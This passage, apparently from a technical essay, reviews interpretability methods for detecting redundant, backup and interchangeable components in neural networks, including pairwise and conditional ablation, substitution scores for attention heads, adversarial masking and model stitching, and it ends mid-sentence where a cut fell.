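In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then removed neurons from its first hidden layer of 20, singly and in pairs. The intact network classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing one particular neuron lowered this by 44.5 percentage points, but removing any one of four others had little effect. Removing some pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone, and the difference was greatest for neurons 4 and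 16. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the neurons in such pairs represented some of the same features.

Meyes and colleagues measured accuracy, which can fall more when two neurons are removed together than the separate removals would predict, even if the neurons' functions don't overlap. Suppose the correct digit's score leads by 4, and two neurons that respond to different pen strokes each add 3 to the lead. Without one neuron the lead is 1, so the label stays correct. Without both it is −2, and the label changes. The neurons' contributions to the score add, but the label is correct as long as either neuron remains, as with an OR gate. The study also found that removing neurons together could improve accuracy by more than the separate removals combined. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, while removing them separately raised it by 3.14 and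 0.45.

### A test with known pairs

Nobody knows the true roles of the neurons in a trained digit classifier, so it is hard to say how often $J$ is misleading. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial system of 24 components with known roles. Three pairs are redundant, so a module keeps working if either member survives. Three other pairs work only while both members are active, like AND gates. The rest include components that are critical on their own, components that hardly matter, and standby copies.

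The study mainly tested whether a learning algorithm could predict the effects of ablations that nobody had yet performed. In each of 20 versions of the system, the algorithm received the results of all 24 single ablations, 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and eight substitutions of one component for another. These data always omitted at least one redundant pair. Tomaszewski defined $J$ as above, but for the average squared change in the output probability.

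The algorithm ranked redundant pairs with an average precision of 0.54, where 1 would mean that every redundant pair came first. Predicting each joint effect by adding the two single effects scored 0.011, which equals the share of redundant pairs among all pairs (3 of 276). This is expected, because adding the single effects assumes that $J$ is zero for every pair. The algorithm got the sign of $J$ right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of the AND-like pairs.

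Adding the single effects nevertheless gave the most accurate predictions overall, with an average error of 0.004 on the pairs left out of training, compared with 0.027 for the algorithm. Most pairs in the system hardly interact, so assuming no interaction is usually right. On the specially chosen pairs that interact, adding the single effects gave an error of 0.054, compared with 0.028 for the algorithm. A rule can therefore have a low average error on joint ablations and still predict the redundant pairs poorly.

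### Removing the known heads first

If researchers already know which components normally do a job, they can remove those first and look for components that matter more afterwards. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a score for finding backups. Let $S$ be the known set, called the primary set, and let $z_M$ be the model's logits when the components in $M$ are ablated. The score for another component $u$ is

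$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} F v\big].$$

$F$ is the same Fisher matrix that Turner and colleagues used to measure the effectiveness of connections. The first term is the size of $u$'s effect after $S$ is removed, and the second is the size of its effect in the intact model, so the score is positive if $u$ has a larger effect without $S$.

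For the toy networks, we take $A$ as the primary set and replace $\mathcal{E}$ with the squared change in output. The score is then 0.5 for the duplicate and the backup, and −0.5 for the opponent. It is zero for the shared load and for the components with different jobs, because removing $A$ doesn't change what the other component adds to the output. The score therefore avoids the false positive in the last row of the first table, but it still can't distinguish duplicates from backups.

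Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring single components in the intact model may not be enough to find a backup. They construct a network with two candidates that have the same activity and the same response to small changes. One feeds an OR gate alongside the primary set, while the other connects to nothing. Ablating either candidate leaves the output unchanged while the primary set is in place. A researcher can tell which candidate is the backup only after removing that set.

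The test on a real model again used GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. The primary set was the three name mover heads, and the task was to find, among the other 141 heads, the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The score reached an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model and 0.767 for the best that used only the model without its name movers. Comparing the two states thus matters more than measuring either one carefully. Average precision was lower, at 0.557, so the top of the ranking also contained heads that were not among the eight.

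The confirmation is less independent than these figures suggest, because Wang and colleagues picked out the eight heads by what they did after the same three name movers were ablated. Gong and colleagues report that a measurement close to the original one, which requires knowing the two names, scores 0.971. Their own score doesn't require knowing the names, but it partly reproduces the result of an earlier ablation experiment.

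Two controls make the result more convincing. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total effect on the output. Removing the 16 best matches instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of only 0.40, so the score is not just higher for heads that matter more in any damaged model. In the second control, they held the LayerNorm factors at their values from the intact model to exclude the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda had described, and the AUROC rose to 0.983.

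They then tested whether the heads they had found caused the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their intact outputs, it fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

Freezing separates backups from duplicates, which the score alone cannot do. A component is a backup if its score is positive and freezing it does harm. The eight heads meet both conditions as a group, but the researchers froze all eight together, so one or two of them could still be duplicates. The documented backups already contributed to the output before the name movers were removed. Their combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed, and it grew in steps as more of them were removed.

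The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four kinds of head, the score agreed with the repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the heads selected by the score completed a known circuit better than random heads did, and in five of the eight they also did better than the next heads of the same type.

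### When pairs are not enough

Suppose three saturated duplicates feed the output $\min(1, A + B + C)$. Removing any two of them leaves the output unchanged, so $J$ is zero for every pair, as it would be if all three were inert. The loss rises only when all three are removed. In general, ablation can detect $n$ such copies only by removing all $n$ at once.

Removing a known set and then testing other components partly avoids this problem. If the primary set has three heads, removing it changes another head's effect by exactly the sum of seven interactions: three between that head and one primary head, three between it and two primary heads, and one between it and all three. Gong and colleagues obtain this sum from two ablations per candidate head, without measuring the seven terms. But the terms can have opposite signs and cancel, and the method requires knowing the primary set in advance.

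Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, show how much information can be lost when one number describes each pair's interaction. They use a network that computes whether an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and they remove an input by replacing it with a random bit. If any input is missing, the network's output is no better than chance, so two inputs are no better than none and their interaction seems to be zero. When the third input is present, the two interact strongly. Some standard measures give only the zero. Others average the two situations and give plus or minus a quarter, depending on the input. Neither result shows that all three inputs are needed together.

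Aghilar and colleagues instead give each component three numbers, based on how much it lowers the loss when added back to a network from which others are missing. Let $\pi$ be this gain when all the other components under study are missing. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{unique} &= \text{smallest gain in any context}, \\ \text{redundant} &= \pi - \text{smallest gain}, \\ \text{synergistic} &= \text{largest gain} - \pi. \end{aligned}$$

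A redundant component contributes less when other components are present than it does alone, and a synergistic one contributes more. In the odd-or-even network, each input's contribution has a synergistic part of 0.5 and unique and redundant parts of 0. This decomposition also correctly identifies the three saturated duplicates as redundant, since each contributes 0.5 alone and nothing when another copy is present.

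The table applies the definitions to component $A$ in four two-component networks. The last column instead gives the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding $A$ over every order of adding the components.

| Network | Gain alone | Gain with the other present | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated duplicates | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
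| Silent backup | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shared load | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AND gate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three-part description separates the AND gate and the shared load from the others, but it doesn't distinguish duplicates from backups. The Shapley value doesn't distinguish any of the four, but it does show that $A$ takes part in the task, which an ordinary ablation misses in the first two networks.

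### Every subset of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues applied their decomposition to ten of the heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Ten heads have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, few enough to test them all. The researchers replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages and used the negative logit difference as the loss. For each pair of heads, they recorded the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy across the 256 subsets of the other eight.

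| Pairs of heads | Number of pairs | Average strongest synergy | Average strongest redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction head and S-inhibition head | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token head and induction head | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads supply earlier information about repetition. A pair with one head of each type shows the clearest redundancy, although researchers had labeled the two heads differently. The name movers, the best candidates for duplicates, show both redundancy and synergy, depending on which other heads are present. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but their averages show more synergy than redundancy, both for these pairs and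 for pairs with different roles. Each pair's score is the most extreme of 256 values, so a single unusual context can make it high.

One name mover, 9.6, has a unique part of −1.214, meaning that in some context the model does much worse with the head than without it. Aghilar and colleagues link this to backup heads. But a plain backup would give a value of zero, because adding a head changes nothing when its backup already does the job. A large negative value requires another effect, such as other heads overcompensating when 9.6 is missing or counteracting it when it is present.

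### Too many subsets

Few networks are small enough for researchers to test every subset of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of all sizes. More runs can make the measurement of one subset more precise, but each added head doubles the number of subsets to test.

One way to avoid the problem is to use an average such as the Shapley value, which one can estimate from a sample of contexts. *Neuron Shapley*, a method from 2020, averages the effect of removing a neuron over many sets of other neurons. However, different kinds of dependence can produce the same average, as the toy networks show.

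Random subsets can also provide estimates of the unique, redundant and synergistic parts, but these estimates are biased. The unique part is the component's smallest gain in any context, and a sample may miss the context where the gain is smallest, so the estimate of the unique part tends to be too high. If that estimate is negative, the component does harm in at least one context, barring measurement error. Even if it is positive, another component might make this one unnecessary in a context that wasn't tested.

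Random ablation is also unlikely to remove a large group of substitutes together. If each head has a 50% chance of being ablated, a random subset includes all three name movers and all eight backups about once in 2,048 tries. About half the other heads would be ablated too, which makes it hard to attribute the damage to those eleven heads.

Testing more pairs improves predictions when the important interactions involve only two components. In a second experiment, Tomaszewski increased the number of randomly chosen pairs from 4 to 56, and the average prediction error for untested pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. Choosing pairs of components that looked related from their connections and activity was no more efficient than choosing pairs at random.

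### Subsets chosen to do harm

Ablating a large group of components at once can hide damage as well as reveal it. In the earlier cancelling pair, $A$ and $A'$, removing either raises the loss by 0.5 but removing both does no harm, so $J = -1$. The risk grows with the number of components. Someone trying to explain a behaviour with as few components as possible will ablate the rest and check that the output is preserved. With thousands of components to choose from, a search can find a group whose effects happen to cancel, so the output is preserved even though many of the removed components matter.

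A stricter test also ablates subsets of the group. If the components are unused, it shouldn't matter which of them are missing. There are too many subsets to try them all, but one can sample them at random or use a search procedure, called an adversary, to look for the subset whose removal changes the output most.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built this test into the way they divide a network into components. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, is a form of parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which is a weight set in the sense used here. For each token of text, a second network gives every weight set $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the weight set by a number $m_c$, called a mask, which can take any value in the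 range

$$g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

A weight set with an importance of 1 must stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may be kept, weakened or removed. Training lowers the importances as far as possible while keeping the output nearly the same under both random and adversarial masks. So a weight set counts as unused on an input only if any combination of the unused weight sets can be removed with little change to the output.

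Under this definition, both members of the cancelling pair count as used, because removing $A$ while keeping $A'$ is permitted and changes the output. With saturated duplicates, the result depends on how importance is assigned. If $A$ has an importance of 1, $B$ can have an importance of 0, because no mask on $B$ changes the output. The reverse also works, but both can't be 0 at once. So even under this definition, whether a component is unused depends on what else the network keeps. The same is true of a component and its silent backup.

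Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 active weight sets, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. Randomly masking the unimportant sets raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the model had reached after about 27% of its training. Keeping only the important sets raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for importance. These removals are only roughly loss-neutral, since the increases far exceed the tolerance of 0.01 nats that Turner and colleagues used.

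An adversary did much more damage. The table shows how far the output moved from the intact model's output, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps or more, which may mean that some weight sets were wrongly labelled as unused. But they argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose 10,000 unused weight sets each move a logit by a meaningless 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and removing a random half typically moves it by about 0.05. An adversary that removes only the sets pushing upwards lowers it by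 5.

Complete ablation can make important components look unused, but an unrestricted adversary can find combinations that make noise look important. One compromise is to make the adversary use the same combination for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit quirks of individual inputs. How strong to make the adversary is a matter of judgement, like the tolerance in an ordinary ablation test.

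### What a complete set of results would leave open

Testing every subset of components would give the same losses for the saturated duplicates as for $A$ and its silent backup: 0 with both components, 0 with either one and 0.5 with neither. No score based only on these losses can tell the two networks apart. Distinguishing them still requires recording the second component's output or freezing it.

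The results would also apply only to the inputs tested. On inputs of 0 and 1, a network that outputs the capped sum of the earlier neurons $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ gives the same losses as one with two exact copies, although the two neurons differ on other inputs. The results can also depend on the replacement value. For the components with different jobs, $J$ falls from 0.5 to 0 if removed components are set to their averages instead of zero, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently.

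Removing components together would not reveal some duplicates. Tomaszewski's system includes two pairs in which one component is active and the other is a standby copy that does not take over by itself. Removing the active component does harm, but removing the copy does not. If the copy contributes nothing until someone puts it in the active component's place, removing both does the same harm as removing the active one alone, so $J$ is zero. Tomaszewski identified these pairs by substituting the copy for the active component and checking whether the lost function came back.

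## Replacing one component with another

Removal tests measure what a network loses when components are missing. A substitution test shows more directly whether one component can do what another did. Tomaszewski could replace the active component with a standby copy because the artificial system had interchangeable parts. Each component in a trained network has its own inputs and outgoing weights, so researchers first have to decide what counts as replacing one with another.

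Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, leave the second component where it is and change its strength. Their measure, Conditional Functional Substitutability, compares two attention heads in the same layer on one input $x$ at a time:

1. Run the intact network and record its output.
2. Remove head $i$ and measure how far the output moves, using KL divergence. Call this distance $d_i$.
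3. Keep $i$ removed, multiply head $j$'s output by a number $\alpha$, and search for the $\alpha$ that brings the network's output closest to the intact one. Call the distance that remains $r_{ij}$.
4. Calculate the share of the change that $j$ has undone:

$$S_{i \to j} = \frac{d_i - r_{ij}}{d_i}.$$

A score of 1 means $j$ restores the output completely. A score of 0 means no rescaling of $j$ does better than leaving $i$ out. Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves $j$ unchanged, so $S$ can't fall below 0 if the search includes that value.

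The shared-load pair, in which $A = B = x$ and the output is their average, shows this test's advantage over a removal test. We use squared difference in place of KL divergence. When $x = 1$, the intact output is 1 and removing $A$ lowers it to 0.5, a squared difference of 0.25. With $A$ removed, multiplying $B$ by $\alpha$ gives an output of $\alpha/2$, which equals 1 when $\alpha = 2$, so $S = 1$. The test correctly shows that each component can replace the other, even though removing either one alone changes the output.

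### How much one head can recover

Chen and colleagues tested six heads in each of 12 layers on 12 images, with five candidate replacements for each head. They varied how they chose the replacement and whether they fitted its scale to the image.

| Replacement head | Scale fitted to each image? | Average $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| The same head for every image | No | 0.0015 |
| The best head for each image | No | 0.12 |
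| Chosen at random, by closeness, by importance, or fixed | Yes | 0.20–0.26 |
| The best head for each image | Yes | 0.37 |

The best head with the best scale recovered 37% of the change on average. But an arbitrarily chosen head with a fitted scale still recovered more than half as much. Much of the 37% therefore comes from fitting the scale to a known target output, not from any special relation between the two heads.

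The best replacement also varied from image to image. Chen and colleagues tested 72 heads on 32 images, and for the median head, the replacement that was most often best was best on only 31% of the images. If the best of the five candidates were random for each image, that figure would still be about 30%. But the best replacement stayed the same in 83% of cases when an image's colours were changed slightly and in 50% when the image was flipped, compared with 17% for a different image, so the choice is not just measurement noise.

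These figures are evidence against exact duplicates. If one of a head's five candidates were an exact duplicate, it would score 1 whenever the test applied, so it would always be best or tied for best. But for three quarters of the heads, no candidate was best on more than 37.5% of the images. Chen and colleagues conclude that redundancy between heads depends on the input. Their results fit equally well with the weaker claim that, on any given image, some other head can usually be adjusted to repair part of the damage.

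### What the fitted scale rewards

A little geometry explains why an arbitrary head can do so well. Suppose that head $i$ adds a vector $u$ to the network's outputs on some input, that head $j$ adds $v$, and that their effects simply add. Removing $i$ leaves a gap of $u$, and changing $j$'s scale from 1 to $\alpha$ fills $(\alpha - 1)v$ of it. If squared distance measures the gap and $\alpha$ can take any value, the best choice gives

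$$S = \frac{(u \cdot v)^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2 \lVert v \rVert^2} = \cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two effects. KL divergence behaves like a weighted squared distance when changes are small, so a similar formula holds approximately there too. An $S$ of 0.37 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees.

The formula uses only the two heads' effects on the output for this input, not how each head produces its effect. A high $S$ therefore shows that scaling $j$ up or down can move the output in the right direction, but it doesn't show that $j$ computes the same thing as $i$.

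Squaring the cosine also means that a head with the opposite effect scores as highly as one with the same effect. In the cancelling pair, the output is the sum of $A = x$, $A' = -x$ and $B = x$. Removing $A$ lowers the output to 0. Doubling $B$ restores it, but so does multiplying $A'$ by 0, which gives $A'$ a score of 1 as a replacement for $A$. Chen and colleagues searched for $\alpha$ between 0 and 3, so their test allows a multiplier of 0. Reporting $\alpha$ alongside $S$ would separate the two cases, because a true replacement needs $\alpha$ above 1.

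Fitting the scale separately for each input raises the score further. The table compares this with fitting one scale for all inputs, again using squared differences. In each network, $A$ is the component removed.

| Network and replacement | $S$, scale fitted to each input | $S$, one scale for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared load: $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling pair: $A'$ | 1 | 1 |
| Offsetting errors: $B$ | 1 | 0.31 |
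| Different jobs, $A = x_1$ and $B = x_2$: $B$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Saturated duplicates: $B$ | undefined | undefined |
| Silent backup: $C$ | undefined | undefined |

In the different-jobs network, $B$ does not depend on $x_1$, but doubling $B$ still gives the right total when both inputs are 1. When only $x_1$ is 1, no rescaling of $B$ helps. The average is 0.5, although neither component does any of the other's work. Such coincidences are less likely in a network with many outputs, because a single scale factor has to change all of them correctly.

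A low score can also be misleading, because the test scales the whole component and can't strengthen only the relevant part. Suppose a network has two outputs, $A$ adds $x/2$ to the first, and $B$ adds $x/2$ to the first and $x$ to the second. $B$ supplies everything that $A$ does, but doubling $B$ to replace $A$ also doubles the second output. The best compromise is $\alpha = 1.2$, and $S$ is only 0.2.

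The $\cos^2\theta$ formula gives the same score in both directions, but Chen and colleagues found that measured scores often differed. Across 5,760 pairs of heads, the median gap between $S_{i \to j}$ and $S_{j \to i}$ was 0.08. In about 4% of pairs, one direction scored above 0.10 and the other scored zero. Nonlinear effects in later layers and the limited range of $\alpha$ may each explain part of the difference. For example, if $A$ contributes $3x$ and $B$ contributes $x$, replacing $A$ requires multiplying $B$ by 4, which is outside the allowed range, so the score is only 0.89. Replacing $B$ requires multiplying $A$ by only 4/3, so the score is 1.

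### Removals that the test cannot score

$S$ is undefined in the last two rows of the toy table because removing $A$ doesn't change the output, so the denominator is zero. Chen and colleagues skip any removal that changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.00001 or less. The test therefore gives no result for a duplicate or backup that compensates perfectly, which is the case people usually have in mind when they infer redundancy from a harmless removal.

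The score $S$ is still defined for many removals that an ordinary loss tolerance would count as neutral, because its threshold is low and applies to the output rather than the loss. A removal whose errors cancel out in the average loss still changes the output, so it gets a score. In the 12-image experiment, removing a head changed the output by about 0.0115 on average, more than a thousand times the threshold.

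When a second component fully compensates for the removal of the first, researchers need another method, such as Conditional Co-Ablation, which measures the second component after removing the first. They also should not treat a missing or unstable score as evidence that a head has no substitute. Chen and colleagues give this warning about the first epochs of a training run, when removing any head barely changed the output.

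### Similar is not the same as replaceable

Comparing components takes much less computation than intervening on them, but in tests by Chen and colleagues, the similarity of two heads was almost unrelated to how well one replaced the other. They ranked the five candidates for each head by several measures of similarity and compared these rankings with the ranking by $S$. The average rank correlation was 0.02 for similarity of attention patterns, 0.01 for similarity of the directions of the vectors that the heads add to the residual stream, and −0.01 for similarity of weights.

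Taylor importance did better, with a correlation of 0.24. It uses a gradient to estimate how much removing a head would matter, so it describes the candidate head alone, not its relation to the missing head. The correlation probably arises because amplifying a head that already has a strong effect can change the output more.

One component can replace another even if their weights are very different. In the tanh networks, the units $5\tanh(x + 0.5)$ and $-5\tanh(-x - 0.5)$ contribute the same amount to the output on every input, but their weights, $(5, 1, 0.5)$ and $(-5, -1, -0.5)$, have opposite signs, as do their activities before the outgoing weight. Components can also be interchangeable when they add different vectors to the residual stream. If later layers depend only on the sum of two coordinates, adding $(1, 0)$ has the same effect as adding $(0, 1)$.

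Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a general version for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. As with synchronised ReLUs, one can mix the hidden activities and undo the mixing in the next layer. This gives so much freedom that, in one example, they arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's performance.

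Similar weights or activities also don't guarantee that one component can replace another. Two neurons may both compute $x$, but if one feeds the first output and the other the second, neither can replace the other. Two heads may add $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ to the stream, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If later layers read only the second coordinate, replacing one head's contribution with the other's reverses the signal. Exactly equal contributions from two heads in the same layer would be sufficient, because removing one and doubling the other would leave the stream unchanged. Similarity measures rarely find exact equality, and they don't show whether the remaining difference matters.

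The same weights can also function differently in different layers. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) moved attention heads to nearby layers of SegFormer, a transformer that labels the regions of an image. Some heads remained useful after the move, but retraining the moved head alone was not enough. Also adjusting the representation fed into it worked better. The paper concludes that a head's function depends on how earlier layers prepare its input as well as on its own weights.

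These examples show that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. Braun, Grant and Saxe also found that the freedom shrinks when a network has to withstand noise in its weights or is limited to the solutions with the smallest weights. Training often favours small weights, so similarity may still be a useful clue in practice, although it was of no use in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

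### From pairs of heads to whole layers

Several removed heads may depend on the same replacement, so good scores for individual pairs don't guarantee that a small group can replace the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore tried every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 heads in the last layer of ViT-B/16, an image classifier. For each of 448 images, they picked the subset that best preserved the intact model's output and compared it with the heads ranked highest by Taylor importance.

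| Heads kept | KL divergence, best subset | KL divergence, Taylor | Label unchanged, best subset | Label unchanged, Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The search tried every subset and kept the best, so it was certain to do at least as well as Taylor importance. The size of the difference shows how much a ranking of single heads misses. But the search did not rescale any heads, and it could pick subsets in which the effects of the missing heads happened to cancel on that image. The result is therefore an upper limit on how many heads this layer can spare, and it does not show that the remaining heads replaced the others.

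In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose heads without knowing the answer in advance. They trained a small network on 4,096 images to predict from the layer's input which heads to keep, then tested it on the other 448. Its choices gave a KL divergence 43 to 49% lower than Taylor's. The heads a layer can spare on a given image are therefore at least partly predictable, although the training used the results of joint removals as well as the pairwise scores.

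They also measured the best available replacement in models of different sizes. Larger models usually have more heads per layer and therefore more candidates, so the researchers repeated the measurement with only two candidates for each head.

| Family, smallest to largest model | Average $S$, best of all candidates | Average $S$, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, 5.7 to 304 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
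| BERT, 4.4 to 335 million | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14.8 billion | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.27 |

In the ViT family, most of the increase disappears with two candidates, and the two middle-sized models scored about 0.29, below the smallest model. Chen and colleagues argue that extra candidates are a real feature of a larger model, because they give it more ways to produce the same effect. That is reasonable as a measure of how replaceable a head is, but it doesn't show that heads in larger models do more similar things. The evidence for that is better in Qwen2.5, where the score rose steadily even with two candidates, although it comes from only 32 passages of text.

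The number of candidates also affects Chen and colleagues' finding that less replaceable heads go with better performance. They trained three language models with the same number of parameters but 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. As the number of heads rose, the best available score went from 0.20 to 0.21 to 0.26, and the loss got slightly worse, from 3.571 to 3.578. With two candidates, the scores were 0.14, 0.12 and 0.14, with no such trend. They describe the relationship as an association, since changing the number of heads also changes what the model can easily learn.

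### Stitching two networks together

Researchers have longer experience with a larger kind of substitution. In model stitching, one takes the early layers of one network (the sender), attaches them to the late layers of another (the receiver), and trains a simple layer between them while both networks stay frozen. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

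$$\min_{s}\, L\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r\big) - L(A),$$

where $r$ is the sender's early layers, $A_{>\ell}$ is everything after layer $\ell$ in the receiver $A$, and $s$ is the stitching layer, usually a linear map. A small penalty means that the sender's layers can take the place of the receiver's.

Bansal and colleagues preferred stitching to centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity measure. Appending a thousand random numbers to a network's activity lowers its CKA with the original, although a stitching layer can give them zero weight. Networks that differed only in their starting weights could be stitched with at most a 3% increase in error. As a control, stitching in an untrained network gave a high penalty, particularly at later layers. When the receiver's weights could change too, the test could fail to distinguish trained from untrained senders. Letting a network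 readjust after a removal creates the same problem.

The control shows that the stitching layer can't turn just any activity into something useful, but not that a successful stitch reproduces the receiver's normal input. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every pair of layers in 16 small image classifiers. They found that late layers of a sender could feed almost any earlier layer of a receiver with high accuracy, though they had expected each layer to fit only a few neighbours. Late layers may retain the information that early ones need, they suggested, or the stitching layer may find unusual activity that triggers the right labels. Their measurements did not settle which explanation was correct.

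Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They compared two ways of training the stitching layer, a distinction from *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). *Task loss matching* trains the layer so that the stitched network gives the right answers. *Direct matching* trains it to reproduce the activity that the receiver's own early layers would have produced.

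They then stitched networks to themselves, where every layer should be its own best match. Direct matching always picked the layer itself, but task loss matching did so only 64% of the time in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. A detector trained on the receiver's normal activity could usually distinguish the stitched activity from it almost perfectly, even when the stitched network classified images well. The training had improved accuracy by moving the stitched activity away from normal, in some cases even when it started from a perfect match.

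Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together representations with nothing relevant in common. They fed representations from a network trained only on plain patches of colour into a receiver trained on grey handwritten digits, and the combination sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy. Random noise also worked if it was clustered by class. When they fed this noise into the later blocks of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 100%, compared with 76% for the intact classifier on real photographs. The stitching layer only had to map each cluster to some activity that the receiver classifies with the required label.

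In another of their experiments, a digit classifier stitched to itself learned to label each digit as the next one, labeling a 0 as a 1, for example. The original network can tell 0 from 1, so it must represent them differently. The successful stitch therefore can't have preserved what the activity represented.

Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity think that task loss matching can still give evidence that two representations are not functionally similar. Smith and colleagues reply, in effect, that training may have missed a mapping that exists. Direct matching avoids much of this uncertainty because the best linear map has an exact solution. But it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore, which is the weakness Bansal and colleagues saw in CKA.

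Conditional Functional Substitutability is less open to such tricks than stitching because it adjusts a single number, whereas a stitching layer may have thousands of weights, and because it compares the whole output with the intact model's. But it is more open to them because it fits that number to each input and scores the result on the same input, while stitching fits one map and tests it on new data. A stricter substitution test would choose the replacement head and its scale on one set of inputs and score them on another. The closest test in Chen and colleagues' study used a fixed head without fitting a scale to each image, and it recovered almost nothing.

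A remedy proposed for stitching could also help when replacing components. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) start with random noise and adjust it until the sender responds almost exactly as it does to a real image. They train the stitching layer on these artificial images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. A receiver that relies on the same cues as the sender should also respond to an artificial image much as it does to the original. If it relies on different cues, its responses to the artificial images will be poor training targets and the stitched network will do badly. On networks trained to use different cues, the method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed.

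The corresponding check for two components is to find inputs for which one gives the same output and see whether the other does too. The neurons $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ agree when $x$ is 0 or 1. But the second gives 0 for both $x = 0$ and $x = 0.25$, while the first gives 0 and 0.25, so they don't compute the same function, even up to scale. Unlike $S$, this check doesn't require removing anything, so it also works on components whose removal would leave the output unchanged. But the input that reveals a difference may lie outside the data, as 0.25 does here, and anyone who defines a component's role by its training distribution can then dismiss the difference as irrelevant.

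## What understanding adds to a passed test

Claim 3 is that passing the ablation test is all there is to knowing that two components do the same job. To judge this claim, we need to define "the same job", which is hard.

### An attempt to define "doing the same thing"

In 2022 John Wentworth asked teams in a short research sprint to make an intuitive argument about training precise. The argument is that a network that compresses its training data can store it in fewer weights, which leaves more weights free to vary without raising the loss. More settings of the weights therefore give a compressed solution, so training is more likely to find one. Formalizing this involves defining what it means for two settings of the weights to "do the same thing" internally. Wentworth wanted definitions that researchers could test on a trained network, apply to very different systems, perhaps even biological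 ones, and use in a proof.

One team began by considering when two solutions to a Rubik's cube are the same. Replacing a clockwise quarter turn with three anticlockwise ones leaves the cube in the same position, so the altered sequence seems to be the same solution. This suggests comparing intermediate positions. But someone who normally solves the white face first and the yellow face last could reverse the order. That also feels like the same method, even though the two solutions share only their starting and final positions, and the team saw no simple way to translate one's positions into the other's.

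The team compared intermediate states anyway. For a layer $x$ of one network and a layer $y$ of another, it calculated

$$R(x, y) = \frac{I(x; y)}{H(x) + H(y) - I(x; y)},$$

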